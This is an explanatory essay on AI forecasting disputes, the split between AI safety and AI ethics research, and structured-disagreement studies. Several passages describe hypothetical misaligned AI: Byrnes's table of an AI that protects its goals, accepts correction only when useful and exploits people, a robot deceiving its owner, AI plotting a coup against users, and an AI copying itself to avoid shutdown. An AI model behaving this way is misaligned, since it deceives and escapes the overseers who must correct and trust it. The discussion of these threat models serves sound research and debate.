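In their April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in such tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit.

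Alexander and his co-authors saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. They wrote that evolution on the African savannah did not select for the best possible forecasting score. Narayanan and Kapoor found this baffling, because their essay has a section arguing that biology does not fix human ability. By "human" they mean people with all their training, data and tools, including AI.

Their complaint is only partly fair. The AI Futures Project also discusses tools at length, and argues that someone writing in 1980 would have mistaken professional pundits for the limit of forecasting skill. Both sides therefore agree that better tools make people better forecasters. They also nearly agree on how much further forecasting can improve, since Alexander and his co-authors say the remaining room for improvement "may not be very much". They disagree about how many other skills have so little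 room left. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks, as it has in chess, while the *AI 2027* group suspects that most skills have a ceiling above the current human level.

### How tight are the bundles?

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Some mixtures are inconsistent. For example, a person who expects a superintelligence to remove institutional obstacles by 2030 cannot also expect those obstacles to delay economic change until 2060.

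But the same guide says that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson takes such a position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). As Kapoor and Narayanan describe it in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Thompson agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify extraordinary government action. They acknowledge that many readers combine these views. They also give a reason why the combination makes sense: a firm must reorganise before it gains much from AI, while an attacker can do harm without waiting for that.

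Someone can also give one worldview a 70% chance of being correct and the other 30%, and so hold a middle position without contradicting themselves. The claim about bundles is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why people misread each other than as a reason to choose a side. The two groups' later joint statement also suggests that they could separate many of their claims from the rest of their worldviews.

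### Can a near-tautology be wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and they call it "a very weak claim". They add that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own view tautological. This seems to have happened to Narayanan when he discussed companies run by AI with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines and risk. In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, he recalls feeling that he was stating a tautology and struggling to identify the assumptions that led Cotra to disagree.

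A tautology rules nothing out, so no evidence can count against it. Some critics suspect that "normal" rules out very little. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. It is hard to say what "normal" would rule out if it covers that world.

The thesis does include predictions that could fail. Forecasting tournaments can test its prediction about elections, as long as the organisers decide beforehand which tools the human teams may use. Otherwise a team that copied an AI's answers would tie with the AI and appear to confirm the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They say that if AI reached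 those capabilities, their claims about outside obstacles would come under much more strain.

Self-improvement would also count against them, although they do not treat it as a crux. The September guide says that the thesis holds even if AI improves itself, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework depends on self-improvement not causing a discontinuity. He also pointed out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean an automated search through small design changes, or replacing the entire worldwide community of AI researchers. A company could truthfully announce the first, and Narayanan would be right to dismiss it. To make the condition testable, he would need to say in advance what evidence would show that a company had achieved something closer to the second.

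Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a single product should change anyone's mind. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025, interest in their April essay surged, and they told their new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so one model's performance neither supports nor refutes it. This position is consistent, but it means the thesis must be tested mainly against evidence about the economy, which accumulates slowly and may not distinguish between the worldviews for some time. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects, AI's effects may arrive gradually only "at first", and a fast takeoff could begin with the same few years of gradual change.

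Alexander and his co-authors have set a deadline for their 2025 forecast, which will have failed if recursive self-improvement has not begun by 2035. Until then, they can reconcile a year of slow progress with their view as easily as Narayanan and Kapoor can reconcile an impressive model with theirs.

### Conversation or written rebuttal

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the *AI 2027* group point by point, because they expected to talk past Alexander in turn. They prefer moderated conversations and had taken part in 8 to 10 of them within a year. In conversation, people can correct a misreading immediately, and they are freer to ask questions that might sound stupid because they can edit the recording before publishing it.

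The evidence for this preference is mixed. Kokotajlo made his concession about social predictions in a spoken discussion. But by the time the written reply appeared, he and his co-author Eli Lifland had already held three debates with Kapoor or Narayanan, and Narayanan and Kapoor still did not recognise the cruxes it named. Alexander was not one of the debaters, which may be part of the reason. Narayanan's difficulty with Cotra's assumptions also arose in a direct discussion. Writing lets readers check what each side wrote, as with the complaint about biology, and a refusal to reply in writing leaves specific objections without a rebuttal.

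### Clashing intuitions about alignment

People who work on the same technical problem can also find each other's reasoning alien. Steven Byrnes (2025) describes such a clash among alignment researchers in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. One side expects powerful AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly and seek power. The other observes that people and current language models mostly do not behave like that. The first side accuses the second of assuming the future will resemble the present, and the second accuses the first of abstract theorising. Byrnes belongs to the first side but thinks it should explain why people are not ruthless.

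His explanation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a reward. Byrnes thinks the brain works partly this way, and that one of its rewards, which he calls Approval Reward, comes from other people's approval. A person feels good when talking to a friend who seems pleased, and the brain produces a similar signal when the person only imagines what the friend would think. People therefore take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. The robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, and might deceive him to make that happen.

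Byrnes argues that six common intuitions depend on Approval Reward and would be misleading guides to an AI without it.

| Human intuition | What Byrnes expects of an AI without Approval Reward |
|---|---|
| Goals naturally change over the years | It protects its current goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them |
| Considered desires differ from mere urges | It has no separate source of higher desires, so reflection changes little |
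| Helpfulness and accepting correction come naturally | It accepts correction only when this serves its goals |
| Unconventional long-term scheming is rare and suspicious | It plans for distant outcomes as a matter of course |
| Most people uphold norms and institutions | It breaks any rule that it can profitably break |
| Treating people as objects to exploit is abnormal | It exploits people by default, as it would any other mechanism |

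On this account, the two sides disagree about whether future AIs will have something like Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks that depends on the AI's design. Language models imitate people and show some of the same behaviour. He takes no position on whether this would last as they became more powerful, because he does not expect them to reach AGI. He expects AGI to come from a more brain-like kind of reinforcement learning. Such a system would lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately added it, and nobody yet knows how to do that. His view also mixes the two worldviews, since he considers language-model techniques potentially safe but fears what will replace them.

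Approval Reward remains a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes did not test whether researchers' opinions about alignment follow from their assumptions about Approval Reward. An optimistic reader commented on Byrnes's post, welcoming the attempt to identify a crux but finding the history of engineering complex systems more informative than comparisons with people. Byrnes replied that he had worked for a firm that built guidance systems for nuclear weapons, where the engineers knew what the system should do in every situation it might face. He could not imagine applying their methods to millions of AIs that start and run companies on their own.

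The same reader argued that building products that work with high reliability solves much of the alignment problem. Byrnes saw high reliability as "part of the problem". The target of a coup, he wrote, is better off if the plotters have dementia, and before the coup their competence looks like good service. The reader counted each reliable product as evidence of safety, while Byrnes did so only if the system was too simple to plot, as a spreadsheet is. To tell which interpretation is right, researchers would need to observe a capable AI that could gain by betraying its users and believed it could get away with it.

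### Trust in theory and deference to experts

Someone can find no mistake in an argument and still not believe its conclusion. This can be reasonable if arguments of that kind often fail for reasons nobody noticed in advance, though people who trust theory find it evasive. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has ten steps. A reader who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 35%. A reader who gives each step 80% should give it about 11%, so a small disagreement about each step leads to a roughly threefold difference in the conclusion.

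This calculation favours the sceptic only if the argument is a single chain. Another reader of Byrnes's post argued that ruthless AI could arise in many separate ways. Five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, would together have a 67% chance of producing it. Part of the dispute over theory is therefore whether a catastrophe needs many things to go wrong or only one of several.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates for AI catastrophe. In passages quoted in the AI Futures Project reply, they say that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, like the one insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Alexander and his co-authors respond that the basis for estimating the probability of nuclear war is little better,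 yet the April essay does not count nuclear war as speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. They add that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust without a precise model of that either. This second point is strong because it shows that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their standard to every risk.

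Alexander and his co-authors also compare the dispute to one about COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the rapid spread in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who thought the worst scenarios unlikely even if they could not say exactly why. The growthers were right. But the reply also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing, and two cases are not enough to show which approach is more reliable. Finding out would require a list of similar warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

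People who defer to experts must still decide who the experts are. Alexander and his co-authors cite the AI companies' own plans to speed up AI research with AI. Narayanan suggests that people who have tried to deploy AI without much success may know something about its limits that the industry does not. Cowen noted that thinking in base rates has often proved more reliable than expert opinion. Someone who defers to the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 will start from a much higher estimate than someone who defers to the superforecasters of 2022, and only part of that gap exists because the two groups answered different questions.

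Deference can also distort the opinions that people defer to. Geoffrey Hinton's lower figure already takes into account the views of less worried colleagues, so anyone who averages it with those colleagues' estimates counts their views twice.

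## The separation of AI safety and AI ethics research

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters misunderstood one another even though they had read each other's work. Many researchers in AI safety and AI ethics don't read each other's work at all. AI safety research developed around risks from advanced AI, and AI ethics research around injustice and harm from systems already in use. People in the two fields study some of the same problems, but they seldom write papers together or discuss each other's positions in print, so a wrong impression of the other field can last for years.

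### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* made an older tension between the fields public. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One of the works it cites in support is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models.

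Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose paper the letter had cited, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They repeated their objection that such language oversells the products and excuses the companies, and complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, such as the theft of data to build products. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four co-authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

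Each side misdescribed the other to some extent. The letter's drafters used the 2021 paper to support a premise that Gebru and her co-authors reject. Gebru and her co-authors listed synthetic media among the harms the letter did not address, although they agreed with its proposal to watermark such media. The letter also called for independent audits and for liability when AI causes harm, which is close to the transparency and accountability they wanted. The two sides disagreed more deeply about who should decide what gets built. The letter called for giving society time to adapt to AI. Gebru and her co-authors did not think society should adapt to what a few companies choose to build, and wanted gig workers, artists and traumatised content moderators to have a say.

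Two months later, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The editors of *Nature* then published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

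### Complaints and real differences

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collect each field's complaints about the other, although they consider the picture of two opposing camps a caricature. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, come from a narrow range of backgrounds and overlook harm that falls mainly on minorities. Safety researchers complain that ethics researchers dismiss uncontrollable AI with insults instead of sound arguments, and they compare work on present harms alone to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

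Some of the friction comes from how the researchers talk to each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), recounts a second-hand story about safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked attendees why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such direct questions may be normal among safety researchers, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated and became more distrustful.

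Bristow and colleagues also identify real differences. The main one is probably how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement also breeds suspicion, because those who consider the danger negligible may wonder why others keep talking about it. The fields also differ in values. Safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now. Even researchers who agreed on every probability could therefore disagree about how to spend money.

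### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the fields collaborate. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. They selected papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, about 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% both.

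They then drew a network in which a line joins two researchers who have written a paper together. They measured homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, as the share of lines that join two researchers from the same field. It was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if researchers had chosen their co-authors without regard to field. It was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall figure because each collaboration between the fields counts against both of them, but only once in the total.

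However, this calculation probably ignores many researchers who work in both fields. The network covers 4,564 researchers with at least two papers each, and 51% of them matched terms from both lists. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation had only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed researchers out or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the specialists. The result also depends on which terms are assigned to each field. The safety list includes "explainability" and "AI transparency", and the ethics list includes "AI governance", although both fields work on all of these.

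The table gives the share of pairs of people who are within a given number of steps of each other in the network. Two co-authors are one step apart, a person and a co-author's co-author are two steps apart, and so on.

| Pair of researchers | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each field | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

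Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of mixed pairs, meaning one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, were within five steps of each other. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the separation is real but modest. Mixed pairs are more likely to be within five steps than pairs of ethics researchers, because ethics researchers are only loosely connected among themselves. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a field is too small to distinguish from chance.

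The researchers who connect AI safety and AI ethics are mostly the best-connected ones. The top 1%, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration arises because prolific researchers are central to any such network. It is therefore weak evidence for Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. Their removal test provides better evidence. When they removed the 400 best-connected people, homophily, the tendency of researchers to connect within their own field, rose to 90.7%, which suggests that these people had done a disproportionate share of the work across fields.

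### Silence in print

Researchers can read and answer people they never write with, so co-authorship may exaggerate the separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of the papers. In the version revised in October 2026, the language model GPT-6 Luna scored 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. The two scores define four modes.

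| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers account for 26 of the 32 confrontations. Safety papers account for 38 of the 59 cases of bridging and 48 of the 72 cases of coexistence. This pattern fits the history of the conflict, in which ethics researchers have more often felt that the other field was taking over their subject. People who feel they are winning attention have less reason to attack, so these counts do not show that safety researchers are more open-minded.

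"Disengagement" is a misleading label for most of the 3,392 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a refusal to engage, but the model scored only whether a paper discussed the other field. Many of the papers cover technical subjects, such as mislabelled training data or the measurement of fairness, and leaving the other field out of such a paper is not in itself a refusal to engage with it. Under the scoring instructions, using the other field's topics or methods does not count as engagement either. A quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field, most of them only in passing. Measuring refusal would require identifying the papers that had a reason to discuss the other field and counting how many did not.

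The model's scores call for some caution. Human reviewers checked 272 papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report their agreement with the model as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the reviewers saw the model's reasons, but reading those reasons could have swayed them. Scoring errors hardly affect the finding that most papers don't discuss the other field, but they matter a great deal for the rare modes. Misclassifying just 1% of the papers that don't discuss the other field would affect 34 papers, more than the whole confrontation category contains.

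AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely engage with one another, though they share many problems. Both study how to explain what an AI system does, but ethics researchers mainly want explanations that affected people can act on, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Both doubt that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. Both also work on weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and systems that fail when conditions change. Papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss which values AI should serve and how to govern it, and rarely cover engineering.

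Even these papers rarely reject a concern outright. In the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, the model classified about 71% of 1,254 positions on particular risks or remedies as endorsements, 26% as qualified and 1.4% as opposed. The hostility of the open letters is therefore mostly missing from the research literature. It may be common on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, which the study does not cover.

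### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ethics researchers often object that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI does now. This could mean that the warnings make the public less worried about present harm, that they divert money, or that they take up policymakers' time. Experiments have mainly tested the claim about the public.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and,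 in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of whether AI could cause immediate harm rose too, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. Respondents consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

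The experiments give no consistent sign of distraction. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which supports the distraction claim, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be chance.

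But participants rated each risk separately and could give all of them high scores, whereas an editor filling a front page has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. Hoes qualified her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A post by someone worried about existential risk, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and called the distraction claim untrue. It welcomed the finding but complained that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom".

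Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages and report that concern rises more readily when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

None of this shows whether money or policy attention has moved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Roytburg and Miller say that the 2025 International AI Safety Report concentrates on technical control and largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics leave out long-term catastrophic risks. According to *How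 could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that these must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

These examples show what policymakers discussed, but not what they would have discussed otherwise. The same problem affects arguments about funding. A donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention, in which case ethics researchers lost nothing. But when a government divides a fixed AI budget between the two fields, more money for one leaves less for the other. Researchers could look for both kinds of case in grant records. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their study, though they acknowledge that it may be among the main causes of the conflict.

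### Whether to join the fields

The best argument for joint work is that a fix from one field can worsen a problem the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an earlier review which found that methods for making language models less toxic had biased their predictions against marginalised groups. Measuring only toxicity would have shown an improvement and missed the bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose systematic studies of how such safeguards interact, and a shared account of what tests of AI systems can and cannot establish. Roytburg and Miller suggest benchmarks that check both whether a model resists misuse and whether it treats groups fairly, and conferences where reviewers from both fields judge joint papers. They also think that safety researchers' tools for looking inside models could help ethics researchers audit them.

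Experts' main concerns also span both fields. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

Still, neither bibliometric study tested whether joint work produces better research, and there are reasons to keep the fields distinct. Engineers already complain that ethics researchers' recommendations are too broad to implement. If ethics researchers had to express everything as a benchmark, they might drop the questions no benchmark can answer, such as who should own these systems and whether anyone should build them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the fields but accept that doing so could weaken AI governance in some cases, and that some disagreements reflect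 legitimate differences in values. In some models of scientific communities, groups can learn more when they work apart for a while.

Some critics reject any attempt to bridge the two fields, while others would accept one on conditions. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk helps AI companies attract investors, recruit staff and influence regulation, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could concede this without changing their estimate of the risk.

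People can also cooperate on policy without merging their research or deciding whether present harms or future threats matter more. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both.

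## Structured disagreement and the eight-week study of forecasters and experts

Researchers who never read one another's work or meet cannot find out where they differ. An organiser can help by bringing opponents together, giving them a procedure to follow and recording any changes in their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, did this in spring 2023. It recruited two groups, 22 people in total, whose median estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of 250, and gave them eight weeks to find out why.

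### Three tools

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux in the 2010s as a procedure for two people who disagree. They first state their disagreement precisely enough that both would recognise an answer. Each then lists the beliefs behind their position and asks of each one, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my mind?" If the answer is yes, the belief is a crux. They compare lists and look for a double crux, a statement that one believes and the other doesn't. Learning that they were wrong about this statement would change either person's mind about the original question, so they argue about the statement instead. If they can't settle it, they look for a double crux beneath it.

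Suppose Anna wants governments to halt the training of larger AI models and Ben does not. Anna would drop her demand if testers could reliably tell when a model was deceiving them. Ben believes they can, and would support a halt if they couldn't. The reliability of the tests is a double crux, so the two can stop arguing about halts and examine the tests. But if Ben opposes a halt only because he expects some countries to ignore it, the tests are a crux for Anna alone, and studying them could change only her mind.

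An ideological Turing test checks whether someone understands an opposing view. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Someone answers questions as if they held their opponents' view, and judges who hold that view read the answers alongside answers from people who share it. The impostor passes if the judges can't pick them out, even if they still reject everything they wrote. This is harder than writing a fair summary, because insiders notice odd vocabulary and misplaced emphasis.

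In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design and carry out a study together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Institute's report on the eight-week study, describes the usual rules. Each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly, often with a neutral umpire, and both agree beforehand which data would move them towards the other's position.

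Opposing sides find it hard to agree on good tests. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that the search for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral matters. Participants also seldom change sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaboration had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit. There was therefore little reason to expect the AI study to convert many people.

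### The tournament that came first

The study followed the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts on 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

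The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the near future, so their near-term forecasts did not seem to explain the disagreement.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander discussed why the participants failed to converge. He suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another thought that discussion within the teams had dwindled. The Institute designed the 2023 study partly to test these complaints.

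### How the eight weeks worked

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. To find 11 "concerned" participants, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI. They expected these participants to put the chance above 10%, but three put it at 10% or less.

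The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes cases where an AI took permanent control but left most people alive and working.

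The Institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before the project began, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no equivalent sceptical reading for the concerned group, so the study was a better test of whether learning the other side's arguments would change sceptics' minds than of whether it would change concerned participants' minds.

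Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussion on the project's online forum became combative. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

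### Small changes, often for outside reasons

Over the eight weeks, the median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The concerned median therefore went from 250 times the sceptical one to about 170 times. The change in the sceptics' median overstates their movement towards the concerned group, because five sceptics raised their forecasts while four lowered them, and their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

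Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and public figures and regulators had begun to take AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One learned that they had overestimated how deadly the arrival of modern humans was for other human species. Another, who went from 65% to 55%, had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone. This lowered their forecast under the study's definition, though they were hardly less worried about AI.

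Other participants did influence a few changes. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, commenting "Wisdom of the crowds." Like Hinton, this sceptic treated other people's estimates as evidence, which few participants did.

### Did the groups understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four hypotheses. The first was that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged properly or did not understand one another. To test this, the researchers asked all participants at the end of the study for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own view with the opposing group's account of them.

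The two groups' accounts of each side's views mostly match. Both said that sceptics think extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is largely theoretical. Both also said that the concerned group thinks alignment is difficult, progress is fast, and competition makes developers careless.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account leaves out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would need many things to go right. This argument mirrors the sceptics' own leading argument. A concerned participant, who appears in the report under the alias Teshi, named the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic who starts from success multiplies together the chances of each step towards extinction and gets a low probability of extinction,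 while a concerned person who starts from failure does the same with the steps towards survival and gets a low probability of survival. A sceptic who missed the concerned group's version would miss much of why the two groups disagree.

The omission is weaker evidence than it appears. The report supports this item on the list with only one concerned participant's survey answer, and nothing indicates that the group considered it the most important. A concerned participant had also made the argument to at least one sceptic, Blake, telling him in a call that very few possible futures "leave humans alive."

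The concerned group's account of the sceptics also has a gap. The main points that the report draws from the concerned group's answers don't include the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon to expect AI capable of causing extinction, though a few concerned participants mentioned delays elsewhere in the survey. The gap matters because timing turned out to be one of the groups' main disagreements.

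The participants did not take an ideological Turing test, in which they would have tried to pass for their opponents. Some sceptics might have failed one. Gus, for example, described extinction as a risk from AI "sentience", though he added that others might call it independent agency. Safety researchers seldom think an AI must be sentient to be dangerous, so the word alone could have given him away. The organisers themselves judged how similar the lists were. They didn't ask participants during the project whether the other group understood them, though some said unprompted that it did not.

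Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first hypothesis "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the evidence is enough to reject the idea that the sceptics had never heard the case for concern, but does not rule out misunderstandings that a good summary can hide. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger correctly says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement, but nobody in the study spent more than about 100 hours.

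### Value of information

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, learning the answer to a well-chosen question about 2030 should bring their views closer together. The study used two measures to compare candidate questions.

Value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the main question (U, for "ultimate") from the answer to another question, the possible crux (C). It depends on how far each answer to C would move the person's estimate of U and how likely they think each answer is. An event that would greatly change someone's estimate therefore has little value of information if they are almost sure it won't happen.

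The study measures movement with a logarithmic score, which gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. On this scale a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. The expected gain in score from replacing an old estimate *q* with a better estimate *p* is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Value of information is the average of this gain over the two possible answers to C:

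P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the gain is about 0.0080 if AI does this and 0.0027 if it doesn't. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

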